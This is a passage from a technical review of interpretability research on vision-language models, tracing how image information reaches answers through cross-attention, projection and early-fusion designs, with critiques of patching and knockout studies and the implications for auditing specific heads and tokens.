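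The second part may also contain image information, because earlier layers may have added it to the text tokens. The same is true of the ordinary layers in a cross-attention design. In both designs, then, the split isolates only the information a head takes directly from the image in that layer.

One of the cross-attention design's two distinctive features is its separate softmax. Closing a gate therefore doesn't shift attention weight onto the text, whereas blocking the image in a projection model does.

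Inserted cross-attention layers also have separate matrices for processing the image, so a researcher can switch these off without changing the matrices that the ordinary layers use for text. In a projection model, image and text tokens share key and value matrices, so disabling those matrices to block the image would also damage text processing.

The separate softmax's weights always sum to one, even when the question has nothing to do with the picture, and the gate can't close for individual questions. For an inserted layer to add little in such cases, most of the weight has to fall on features whose values contribute little or cancel out. This may be one reason some image features get heavy attention without being informative.

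### BLIP and LLaVA

Even if both designs allow the same arithmetic, training could lead their attention heads to do different things. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with BLIP, an older, smaller model. BLIP's text encoder receives image information through cross-attention, and a separate decoder then generates the answer.

They used activation patching, but replaced the random noise of earlier work on BLIP with what they call semantic image pairs. Each pair differs in one labelled property. For instance, one photograph shows a puppy lying on grass and the other a goat lying on grass, and the question asks the model to choose between the two animals. The researchers patched states from the puppy run into the goat run and measured the change in the logit difference:

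$$\Delta = (z'_{\text{puppy}} - z'_{\text{goat}}) - (z_{\text{puppy}} - z_{\text{goat}})$$

where *z* is an answer's raw score in the goat run and *z′* its score after patching. If the goat leads by 2 before the patch and by 0.5 afterwards, the effect is 1.5. In a parallel test the researchers left the image alone and replaced both answer options in the question with wrong options of the same token length from another example.

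The images came from three datasets: SVO-Probes, which has pairs that differ in a subject, verb or object; MIT-States, which has objects in different conditions, such as modern and ancient buildings; and a set of greyscale faces with different emotions. The researchers used 500 examples per task, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. BLIP's overall accuracy was 16.1% on SVO-Probes, 44.6% on MIT-States and 66.1% on the faces, compared with 40.9%, 67.8% and 79.3% for LLaVA. Answers had to match exactly, including capitalization, which helps explain how accuracy could be so low on questions with two options. Because BLIP answered so few SVO-Probes questions correctly, the results for that dataset describe the model on an unusual minority of examples.

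With random noise, patching the feed-forward layers had a substantial effect only at the end of the network, but with image pairs the middle layers mattered too. Pairs in which an image generator had changed part of a photograph gave results similar to the SVO-Probes pairs. The researchers prefer image pairs partly because the results agree with those from text corruption and from earlier studies of language models. That agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method finds the right layers. Two separate photographs of a puppy and a goat also differ in background and lighting, and patching transfers any of those differences that reach the states.

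Golovanevsky and colleagues then looked for heads whose patching effect was at least two standard deviations above the average on all tasks. They found three such cross-attention heads in BLIP and judged their functions from pictures of their attention weights.

| BLIP head | Matters when the researchers change | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 11 | the text | reduces attention to uninformative patches with very large weights |
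| Layer 3, head 0 | the image or the text | links a word to the matching object |
| Layer 5, head 3 | the image | draws attention away from the object (on faces, from uninformative patches) |

For faces, the head in layer 3 linked the emotion word to the area around the mouth. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered under both kinds of corruption seemed only to reduce attention to uninformative patches. The paper gives the number of these heads as seven in one place and six in another. The researchers concluded that BLIP's cross-attention heads ground words in the image, while LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

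The patching results are good evidence that the BLIP heads affect the answers. The conclusion about the two designs is much weaker, because the comparison includes only one model of each kind, and BLIP and LLaVA differ in size, age and training as well as in how the image enters.

The researchers also patched the two models at different positions. In BLIP they patched the correct answer's token in the question. Doing the same in LLaVA had almost no effect (an average of at most 0.016), so they patched the marker that opens the model's reply, where the average effect for some heads reached 0.4. It is easy to see why a head at the word "puppy" would attend to the puppy, but a head at a general marker may instead collect image information already held at other text tokens. Its important connections would then be to those tokens, and a map of its attention to image patches would not show them.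 A BLIP cross-attention head can't collect information from text tokens because it attends only to image features.

The strong form of the claim about LLaVA can't be right. LLaVA's answers to many questions depend on the picture, and only attention can move that information from the image tokens to the position where the answer appears, so some self-attention heads must carry it. Different heads may carry it for different tasks, or it may be spread across so many heads that none stands out, as Kim and colleagues found when they disabled heads one at a time. The study's criterion would miss the heads in either case.

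The evidence also doesn't fully support the names given to the functions. Patching shows that the head in layer 3 matters, and the picture shows that its weights fall on the object, but neither shows that the head matters because of those weights. A more direct test would block only that head's connections to the puppy and compare the effect with blocking the same number of connections elsewhere.

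### An earlier comparison

Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite older evidence that cross-attention models depend more on images. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, studied five models that fill in hidden words in image captions. ViLBERT and LXMERT process image and text separately before letting them interact, while the other three, including VisualBERT, process both together from the start. All five had the same initialization and training procedure, so the comparison is better controlled than the one between BLIP and LLaVA.

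Frank and colleagues removed the image by replacing the features of its regions with the dataset's average features. This worsened word prediction by up to 25%. The effect was largest for ViLBERT and smallest for VisualBERT, which fits the claim that cross-attention models depend more on images. But the researchers concluded that all the designs behaved quite similarly, with images helping to predict words far more than words helped to predict image content. The two models with separate processing differed sharply when predicting image content, with ViLBERT depending on the text the most of all the models and LXMERT the least.

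Replacing only the object that the hidden words described had a fairly small effect compared with replacing the whole image. With no image information, the models also did worse than a text-only model trained on captions, so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliar input rather than lost information. These models are small and predate the current generation, and the test changes only their input, so it offers no evidence about the paths inside Flamingo or Llama 3.2 Vision.

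### Attention that barely changes with the text

Pictures of BLIP's attention suggest that cross-attention maps show which part of the image a word refers to, but the maps in Llama 3.2 Vision look quite different. In *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) summed the attention weights over all heads in each cross-attention layer of the 11B model. Much the same image features received the most attention regardless of the text token, and the pattern changed little from layer to layer. The researchers describe the pattern as independent of the language query, but their direct evidence compares different tokens in a prompt rather than different questions about one picture.

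The researchers used this pattern to make the model run more efficiently. In the first cross-attention layer, each head ranks the image features by the total weight they receive from the text tokens. The software keeps every feature that ranks near the top for at least one head and drops the rest from all later cross-attention layers. They compared this method with keeping every second feature and with keeping a random half.

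| Features kept after the first cross-attention layer | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 41–49%, by attention weight | 71.4 | 1,669.1 | 47.3 | 88.3 |
| Every second feature | 71.8 | 1,627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Random half | 67.0 | 1,537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

The four benchmarks range from multiple-choice questions (SEED-Bench) to open-ended answers (LLaVA-Bench). Choosing features by weight clearly beats choosing them at random, so the weights contain some information about which features are useful. But keeping every second feature, which doesn't use attention weights, does about as well on two benchmarks and slightly better on one of them, probably because neighbouring features contain much of the same information. When the researchers kept only about 14% of the features, the score fell to 62.3 on SEED-Bench and 33.0 on MMVP,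 so some of the dropped features were useful.

The first cross-attention layer also reads all the features before the software drops any, so information from a dropped feature can already be in the text states. Even if the model performs well after features are dropped, its answer may still depend on those parts of the picture.

If the attention map is nearly the same whatever the text, a bright patch on the orange is weak evidence that the model used the orange to answer a question about it, because the patch might be just as bright for a question about the tablecloth. A simple check would be to run both questions on the same picture and compare the maps. Only the difference between them could reflect what the user asked.

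Adding up the heads can hide such differences. Suppose 30 of the 32 heads in a layer put half their weight on the same uninformative feature, while the other two put half of theirs on whatever object the question mentions. The summed weights are 15 and 1, so the map looks constant even though two heads change with the question. The heads do seem to differ in Lee and colleagues' results. When each head selected 15% of the features on SEED-Bench, the heads together selected 40.7%. They would have selected 15% if they all agreed, and about 99% if each chose independently at random.

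A constant pattern would also give an auditor reason to look beyond the cross-attention heads. The value vectors in an inserted layer come from the image alone, so the text can affect a head's output only through the attention weights. If those weights were the same for every text token and every question, the head would add the same summary of the picture to every token. The feed-forward networks and the ordinary layers, where image and text have already mixed, would then have to pick out the colour of the orange from that summary.

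## How does image information reach the answer when it enters as tokens?

In a projection design, image information can reach the last token by two main routes. Suppose the model receives the photograph of the blue orange and then the question "What colour is the fruit?" On the *direct route*, the last token attends to the orange's image tokens. On the *text-mediated route*, question words such as "colour" or "fruit" attend to the image tokens, and the last token then attends to those words.

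An auditor needs to know which route the model takes. On the direct route, the states at the question's words don't affect the colour in the answer. On the text-mediated route, the image tokens stop affecting it partway up the network, once the states at those words encode the colour.

### Two findings in conflict

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) argued for the direct route in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which represents an image as 576 tokens, and first tested where information about an object is located. On 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", they replaced the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours with an average token. This made 87% of the correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random image tokens changed none.

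The researchers then blocked the last token from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours, without changing the tokens themselves. Blocking this attention in layers 1–10 had no effect. Blocking it in layers 15–24 reduced performance to 82% of its original level, and blocking it in all layers reduced it to 67%. They concluded that the last token gets information about the object from the image tokens in the middle to late layers.

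The 67% does not rule out another route, because the model still answered most questions when its last token could not attend to the object. More distant image tokens may have held some of the information. The researchers had also started the model's reply with "It is a", so the tokens for "It" and "is" could still attend to the object and pass on information about it.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also used attention knockout on LLaVA models but reached a different conclusion. They tested six types of question from GQA, a dataset about the objects, attributes and relations in photographs. They found that general features of the picture pass into the question's tokens in the lower layers, and details of the relevant objects follow in the middle layers. The last token then receives this combined information from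 the question's tokens. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, likewise found that most visual information enters the instruction's tokens in shallow layers.

### Giving the image and the question different answers

In July 2026, Salazar and colleagues used activation patching to test both routes on three tasks: recognition (identifying an object), spatial relations (saying where one object is relative to another) and localization (saying where an object is in the picture). Each task included both natural photographs and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes.

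They needed two pictures for every question, each with a different answer. In the synthetic pictures, they changed the shape or moved it. For questions about relations and localization in photographs, they mirrored the image, which swaps left and right. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects that suited the same question, such as "What is the person holding?"

Suppose the person holds a banana in one photograph and a book in the other. The researchers ran the model on the banana photograph but replaced the states of the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from the book run. An answer of "banana" would show that the last token relied on the image tokens, and "book" would show that it relied on the question's tokens.

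| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows the image tokens | Answer follows the question's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Localization | natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

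These figures are for Qwen3-VL-4B. The 8B and 32B versions had the same preferences, the weakest being 79.5% for synthetic relations in the 8B model. Qwen3-VL also adds image features at deeper layers, so it is not a plain projection design. But InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which receive the image only at the input, behaved similarly. The one clear exception was localization in LLaVA, which used the text-mediated route even in synthetic pictures.

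Patching one layer at a time showed when the information moves. For spatial relations, patching the image tokens changed the answer in early layers, patching the question's tokens changed it in the middle, and patching the last token changed it near the end. For recognition, patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer.

Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model can simply look up an object's attribute at the last token, while comparing two objects requires processing at the question's tokens. They explain the switch in localization similarly, arguing that a photograph usually contains other objects, so the model has to find the right one before it can give its location. This explanation is plausible but untested, and adding irrelevant shapes to the synthetic localization pictures would be a simple way to test it.

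The results largely reconcile the earlier studies. Neo and colleagues asked models to name objects, which favours the direct route, while many of Zhang and colleagues' questions were about relations and comparisons.

### Listing the possible answers

The wording of the prompt can also change the route image information takes to the answer. Salazar and colleagues used two prompts to ask for the shape in a picture. One ended with "Answer with a single word", and the other with an instruction to answer only with "circle", "square", "star" or "triangle". Qwen3-VL-4B named every shape correctly with both. Patching the question's tokens never changed the answer to the single-word prompt, but patching them in the middle layers often changed the answer when the prompt listed the shapes.

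Rephrasing the question without listing the possible answers left the route unchanged. Adding the list didn't change the main route for relations or localization. The list may matter for recognition because it places the word "square" after the image, where the model can compare that word with the picture. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types also name the possible answers, which may be another reason they found a text-mediated route.

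*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study of video, points the same way. The researchers gave two models 16 frames from a video, the instruction to choose the correct description, and two options in Italian that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the true description a higher probability than the false one when each appeared as its response. They then blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video in all layers.

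| Text that could not attend to the video | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| No video at all | −13 | −19 | −13 | −15 |

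The numbers are percentage-point changes from a normal accuracy of 67–68% on spatial items and 81% on causal ones. Blocking the instruction and both options removed between 82% and 90% of the benefit of having the video, even though the response could still attend to the video directly.

The small effect of blocking the response from the video is harder to interpret. Testa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the options rather than using information directly from the video. But they used only knockout, so the response might normally use the video directly and fall back on the options when that access is blocked.

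They also tested items about the order of events, where accuracy was only 43–44% even in the normal run. Accuracy was 73–77% when the models could answer "A" or "B" instead, so the scoring method partly explains the low result. The models chose the true description only 13–17% of the time when it contained the Italian equivalent of "while". The temporal results therefore reflect the models' bias toward certain wordings and provide little evidence about how information travels.

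### When a blocked route changes nothing

If Qwen3-VL-4B recognizes objects by the direct route, blocking that route should make it worse at recognizing them. Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to any image token in any layer, and in a separate test blocked the question's tokens instead.

| Task | Images | Normal accuracy | Last token blocked from the image | Question's tokens blocked from the image |
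|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | natural | 97.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Spatial relations | synthetic | 100.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Spatial relations | natural | 85.1% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localization | synthetic | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | natural | 55.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Blocking either route hardly reduced recognition accuracy, yet accuracy without an image is only 9.6% on the photographs and 24.5% on the shapes. The model probably has a fallback route that it uses only when its usual one is unavailable, which would explain why neither route seems to matter on knockout evidence alone.

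To test whether the question's tokens could supply the object's identity, the researchers replaced the picture with random noise and gave those tokens their states from a run on the real picture. The model then named 82% of the objects in photographs and all of the synthetic shapes. With a black picture instead of noise, it named 92% of the objects in photographs. The question's tokens therefore already held the object's identity, although the model followed the image tokens when the two disagreed.

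Because of this result, Salazar and colleagues warn that knockout shows only what a model could do. The same caution applies to patching with a noise image. If they had run only that experiment, they would have concluded that recognition is text-mediated.

The choice of score can also mislead. On synthetic localization, the noise experiment gave a restoration score of only 0.08, but the correct direction ranked above the other three in every case. In 399 of 400 runs, the model's top answer was "center", which was not a permitted answer and took most of the probability. The position was available at the question's tokens despite the low score.

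### When a blocked route destroys the answer

A large loss of accuracy can also mislead. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the question's tokens from attending to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, recognition of synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. But patching in the same model pointed to the direct route from image to answer for recognition, so the drop does not establish that the shape reaches the answer through the question.

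Both results can be right. Patching traces only what differs between two pictures, here the shape. The question's tokens may also depend on something both pictures share, such as a signal that an image is present. If blocking attention removes that signal, the model may fail even though the last token can still attend to the shape.

An example comes from Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, who asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. They had another language model list the objects in each description and compare them with those in the model's normal description. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of listed objects that also appear in the normal description) and recall *R* (the share of the normal description's objects that the new one includes):

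$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because of ambiguities in matching objects, even an undisturbed model scores only about 0.8. Blocking the generated words from attending to the image lowered the score to 0.4. The model still described a black cat in a white sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste. So the words "describe the image" held the gist of the picture, and the model seems to read finer details directly from the image tokens as it writes.

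When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the words of the request instead, the score fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that those words hold an essential summary of the picture. But the examples they give are refusals, in which the model says it can't describe images. The generated words could still attend to every image token, so a zero score for a refusal doesn't show how much visual information was available. Starting the model's reply with "The image shows", as Neo and colleagues did with "It is a", might have prevented the refusal and shown whether the model could still describe the picture.

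Another of their experiments gives better evidence of where the transfer happens. They made the image visible to the rest of the sequence only in layers 20–40, about a quarter of the network, and the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. Access in those middle layers was enough for nearly normal descriptions. This fits the peak at layers 15–24 that Neo and colleagues found in the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, although researchers disagree about which layers matter in other models.

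### Measuring information instead of blocking it

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure the transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. At each layer, they averaged the states of the image tokens into one vector and those of the question's tokens into another. They then split the information that the two vectors hold about the answer into four parts:

$$I = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

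Here *R* is the information that both vectors hold, *U_V* is only in the image vector, *U_L* is only in the question vector, and *S* is available only from both together. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, *U_L* averaged 82% of the total and *U_V* about 6%. The researchers infer that the model translates visual evidence into the question's tokens and then reasons there.

The amounts can't be literal, because the average total is about 22 bits, and that much information about an answer would require at least 4 million possible answers. At best, the figures can be used for comparisons. The abstract also puts *S* below 2%, but the paper's final-layer table gives an average of 1.28 bits, nearly 6% of the total.

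A larger problem is that *U_L* includes any information about the answer that can be inferred from the question's wording alone. Wu and colleagues blocked the question's tokens from attending to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If *U_L* were mostly translated visual evidence, *U_L* should have fallen sharply, but it rose by 9.5% on one question type. The researchers call this compensation, though it could equally mean that *U_L* mostly measures information from the question itself. The study's results are compatible with a text-mediated route but add little to the patching evidence.

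### The heads that carry the information

Even if we know the route, the information may travel through many attention heads. Because disabling heads one at a time misses the important ones, Kim and colleagues used a regression over groups of heads, which they call *head attribution*. For each image, they disabled a random 75% of the heads, recorded the score of the correct answer, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then fitted

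$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

where $x_n$ is 1 if head *n* is on and 0 if it is off, and the scale runs from 0 (all heads disabled) to 1 (all on). The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much head *n* contributes.

A toy example shows why this works. Suppose ten heads can each carry the colour of the orange, and any three are enough for it to reach the answer. Disabling one changes nothing, since nine remain. Now suppose each head stays on with a probability of one in four. If a given head is on, the colour reaches the answer when at least two of the other nine are also on, which happens 70% of the time. If it is off, at least three of the others must be on, which happens 40% of the time. The head's coefficient is therefore about 0.30, although disabling heads one at a time would put its contribution at zero.

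Across the ten projection models tested, the equation explained at least 77% of the variation in the score on average. Most of the important heads were in the middle to late layers, and the models relied on similar heads for similar objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the coefficients stayed much the same when the question was reworded or the images were sketches or clip art. This stability would help an auditor who wanted to monitor a fixed set of heads.

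But the number of heads to monitor depends on the purpose. Kim and colleagues counted how many heads they had to switch on to recover 80% of the score, and how many they had to switch off to bring it below 20%. They had to switch off many more than they had to switch on, and the gap grew with model size. A small set of heads can thus be enough to produce the answer even if switching them off wouldn't prevent it. The method also measures heads in a badly damaged network, so some heads with large coefficients may be fallbacks that contribute little in a normal run.

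Kim and colleagues then kept only the most important heads and tested which text tokens needed to attend to the image. The important tokens were those in the marker that opens the model's reply, while the question's words hardly mattered. LLaVA-1.5-7B splits this marker into five tokens, the last of which is also the last token of the prompt. When only three of the five could attend to the image, the answer kept 97.7% of its score. The researchers conclude that the marker's tokens first take in the meaning of the question and then collect the matching information from the image.

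This agrees with the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for recognition, if the whole marker counts as the end of that route. It also complicates their account of the fallback, because they blocked only the last token, and the rest of the marker could still attend to the image. The noise experiment shows that the question's words can supply the answer, but in the knockout run the marker may have supplied it instead. Blocking the whole marker would help settle this.

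### How large the audit point is

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and 32 layers, so the last token has 576 × 32 = 18,432 connections to the image per head. Counting all five tokens of the marker gives 92,160, and adding a 20-token question gives 460,800. Each token the model then writes can also attend to the image, so a 100-token description adds about 1.8 million connections per head.

An auditor could examine only the middle layers, where most of the transfer seems to happen. That may be good enough for monitoring, but blocking attention in those layers alone is a poor way to keep image information out of the answer. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the object's tokens in layers 15–24 only, the model kept 82% of its performance.

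Where an auditor should look also depends on the kind of question. For an open question about what an object is, the places to check are the image tokens and the components that use them at the end of the prompt. For a question about how two objects are arranged, the place to check is the words of the question, and for a choice between descriptions, it is probably the options. An auditor who has found the route for one kind of question has to repeat the patching after adding a list of answers or switching from simple pictures to photographs. A monitor that tracks only the last token's attention to the image could miss most of the evidence behind an answer about spatial relations.

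Patching can find the route image information takes for a given model and prompt format, but it can't guarantee that other routes stay unused when something disturbs the model. Only a complete cut, which also covers the reply marker and the end-of-image token, rules out every route.

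## What changes when one model is trained on images and text from the start?

In projection designs, the route from image to answer varies with the question, and image information can often take more than one route. In the early-fusion models Chameleon and Emu3, much of it passes through a single position, the end-of-image token. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Narrow Gate* when they compared the two models with four built on pretrained language models.

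Of those four, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Pixtral-12B produce only text, while Janus-1.3B and VILA-U also generate images. All four count as projection designs here because each feeds the image as tokens into a pretrained language model's sequence. Chameleon came in 7 and 34 billion parameter versions. Emu3's developers had released separate versions for generating images and for answering questions about them, so the researchers trained the image-generating version further until it could do both. Their Emu3 results are for this modified model.

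### Separate states for images and text

The researchers first measured the cosine similarity between the states of image and text tokens in 10,000 captioned photographs. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In both Chameleon models, the median similarity stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3 it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

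Clustering the states gave the same result. In Chameleon and Emu3, every cluster at every depth contained only image tokens or only text tokens. In the late layers of the other four models, many clusters contained both.

Image information can still reach the text despite this separation, because an attention head's learned matrices can convert a vector from the image region into one that the text positions can use. If image and text states stay separate to the end, this conversion has to happen somewhere, and the researchers looked for the tokens where it does.

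### Which tokens hold the meaning of the picture?

Researchers gave Chameleon-7B, Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision 10,000 pictures of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by "This animal is a", and measured how the text tokens divided their attention among the tokens of the image part, including the end-of-image token. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40–50% of this attention in layers 2 to 6 and at least 15–20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, it received more than 30–40% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, it received 10–20% in the first layers and less than 10% later.

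On attention alone, though, the most important token in Chameleon-7B would be the last image token, which received between 66% and 86% in the middle and final layers. To find out which of these tokens held any meaning, the researchers used a measure called *neighbourhood overlap*:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_k(i) \cap N_k^{\text{ref}}(i) \right|$$

For each picture *i* of *n*, $N_k(i)$ is the set of *k* = 30 pictures whose states at a given token and layer are most similar to those of picture *i*. The reference set $N_k^{\text{ref}}(i)$ contains the pictures of the same animal, and the score is the fraction of $N_k(i)$ that is also in this set. If 12 of the 30 nearest neighbours of a flamingo picture are also flamingos, that picture scores 0.4. With 100 equally common animals, a picture with randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.01.

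The end-of-image token scored above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3, and its score stayed high through the rest of the network. Chameleon's last image token scored close to zero despite receiving heavy attention, so it looks like an attention sink. The other image tokens held some meaning in the early layers and lost it after about layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the image tokens stayed above 0.4, while the end-of-image token fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. A second test, comparing the states with the meanings of photo captions, gave similar results.

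The score for the ordinary image tokens is an average over single positions, and the same position may show grass in one photograph and feathers in the next. Together, these tokens may therefore hold more information about the animal than the average suggests. The measure also shares a weakness with linear probes, which is that it detects information whether or not the model uses it. In Janus, the end-of-image token scored high from the first layers on, but blocking it made no difference.

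### Blocking the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues ran two knockouts in all layers. The first stopped text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token, and the second stopped them from attending to any image token. Each knockout left the other connection intact. Each cell below gives the normal score, the score with the end-of-image token blocked, and the score with the image tokens blocked.

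| Model | VQAv2 (questions) | MS-COCO (captions) | Flickr30k (captions) | ImageNet (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 / 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.04 / 0.27 | 0.34 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.46 / 0.01 / 0.47 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 / 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.33 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.35 / 0.24 / 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.05 |
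| Pixtral | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.06 |
| Janus | 0.51 / 0.51 / 0.00 | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.06 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.42 / 0.43 / 0.01 | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.08 |

The ImageNet column shows neighbourhood overlap at the model's output, not accuracy. In Chameleon-7B, blocking the end-of-image token lowered the overlap from 0.46 to 0.01, the level of random neighbours, while blocking all the image tokens left it at 0.47. The animal's identity evidently reached the text through the end-of-image token, with no other path needed. Chameleon-34B depended on that token just as much, and blocking it lowered the model's MS-COCO score from 0.47 to 0.01.

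LLaVA-OneVision and the other three projection models showed the reverse pattern. Their captions became worthless when the text couldn't attend to the image tokens, even though the end-of-image token was still available, so in these models that token doesn't even serve as a backup source of image information. Salazar and colleagues suspected that special tokens might carry image information past the blocks they applied in Qwen3-VL. These four results make that somewhat less likely, though Qwen3-VL was not one of the models tested.

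Chameleon's captions rely on more than the end-of-image gate. Blocking the image tokens, which left only the end-of-image token, lowered the 7B model's MS-COCO score from 0.48 to 0.27. Part of this drop may have a cause other than missing information. Blocking only the last image token lowered the score to 0.32, probably by disrupting the attention heads in general, since that token holds almost no meaning but receives most of the attention. The paper concludes that no special token except the end-of-image token matters much, which fits the 34B model better than the 7B model.

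Emu3's result is weaker and mixed. Blocking the end-of-image token lowered its caption scores by about half, but its ImageNet score by only 31% and its VQAv2 score by 16%. Blocking the image tokens lowered the VQAv2 score more, by 26%. The paper describes Emu3's losses from blocking the end-of-image token as roughly 50% across tasks and says that blocking the image tokens hurt both early-fusion models less, but its table contradicts this for VQAv2.

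The VQAv2 scores are also the hardest to interpret, because many of the answers can be guessed from the question's wording alone. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 with the image tokens blocked, probably by guessing. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored 0.00, which is worse than guessing and suggests they stopped giving usable answers. If Chameleon-7B and Emu3 guess about as well as Pixtral, their scores of 0.40 and 0.42 mean the end-of-image token alone supplied little of the information these questions require. Scoring each model without any image would settle this.

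### Why one token can be enough

The end-of-image token comes after every image token and before the question, so it can attend to the whole image, and every later text token can attend to it. In the toy model, image information still leaked to the text through this two-step path after the block, whereas in Chameleon, training has made this path the main route.

One vector can hold this much information, since Chameleon-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries and telling 100 animals apart takes less than seven bits. Text positions can also attend to the token at every layer, as the token's vector changes.

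That explains why a single token can be sufficient, but not why training would favour it. A plausible reason is that positions differ in what they have to predict. Chameleon and Emu3 learned to predict image tokens as well as text, so the state at an image position has to help predict the next piece of the picture. The last image token is always followed by the end-of-image token, and predicting that requires no knowledge of the picture. The end-of-image token is the first position that both has access to the whole image and has to help predict words about it. This would explain the high overlap there and the near-zero overlap one position earlier, but no experiment has tested it directly.

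### Replacing one animal with another

Serra and colleagues also used activation patching, because knockout alone can't show that the end-of-image token carries the animal's identity. They formed ten pairs from 20 kinds of animal, such as flamingo and great grey owl, with 100 pictures of each. They saved the state of the end-of-image token from an owl picture and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a flamingo picture, leaving the flamingo's image tokens in place.

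One measure was the similarity between the patched run's output probabilities *q* and those of the owl run, *p*:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

If the owl run gives "owl" 0.8 and "bird" 0.2, and the patched run gives "owl" 0.6, "flamingo" 0.3 and "bird" 0.1, the similarity is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Similarity peaked at 0.86 in both Chameleon models and at 0.70 in Emu3. The inserted animal became more probable than the one in the picture in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

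The effect rose sharply about 30% of the way through the network. A patch in the first layers probably does little because the end-of-image token still attends to the flamingo in later layers, which overwrites the owl.

This is much stronger evidence than the knockout, but it covers only the identity of the main animal. In projection models, questions about spatial relations take a different route from questions about identity, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true in Chameleon. The 90% figure also comes from comparing only two animals, so the model's top answer may not have been "owl" that often.

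### Training the dependence away

The researchers then removed the dependence by fine-tuning Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token. They trained only small matrices added to the existing weights, for one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 117 updates.

At the start, blocking the token lowered scores sharply, most of all on captions. As training continued, scores with the token blocked rose until they were close to the normal scores, which stayed about the same throughout. The gap remained in a control run with the same data but no mask, so the improvement came from the mask rather than the extra training.

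The architecture of the two models didn't change, so the narrow gate comes from training, not from early fusion itself. An audit showing that the end-of-image token controls a model's answers therefore applies only to the weights tested, because a short round of fine-tuning can move the flow of image information elsewhere without lowering the model's scores. Ordinary fine-tuning did not move it in the control run, but other data or longer training might, so auditors have to repeat the knockout and the patching for each new version.

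The fine-tuned models no longer need the end-of-image token, but they may still use it when it is available and rely on the image tokens only as a fallback. Patching the end-of-image token after fine-tuning would show whether they do.

### What a single channel is good for

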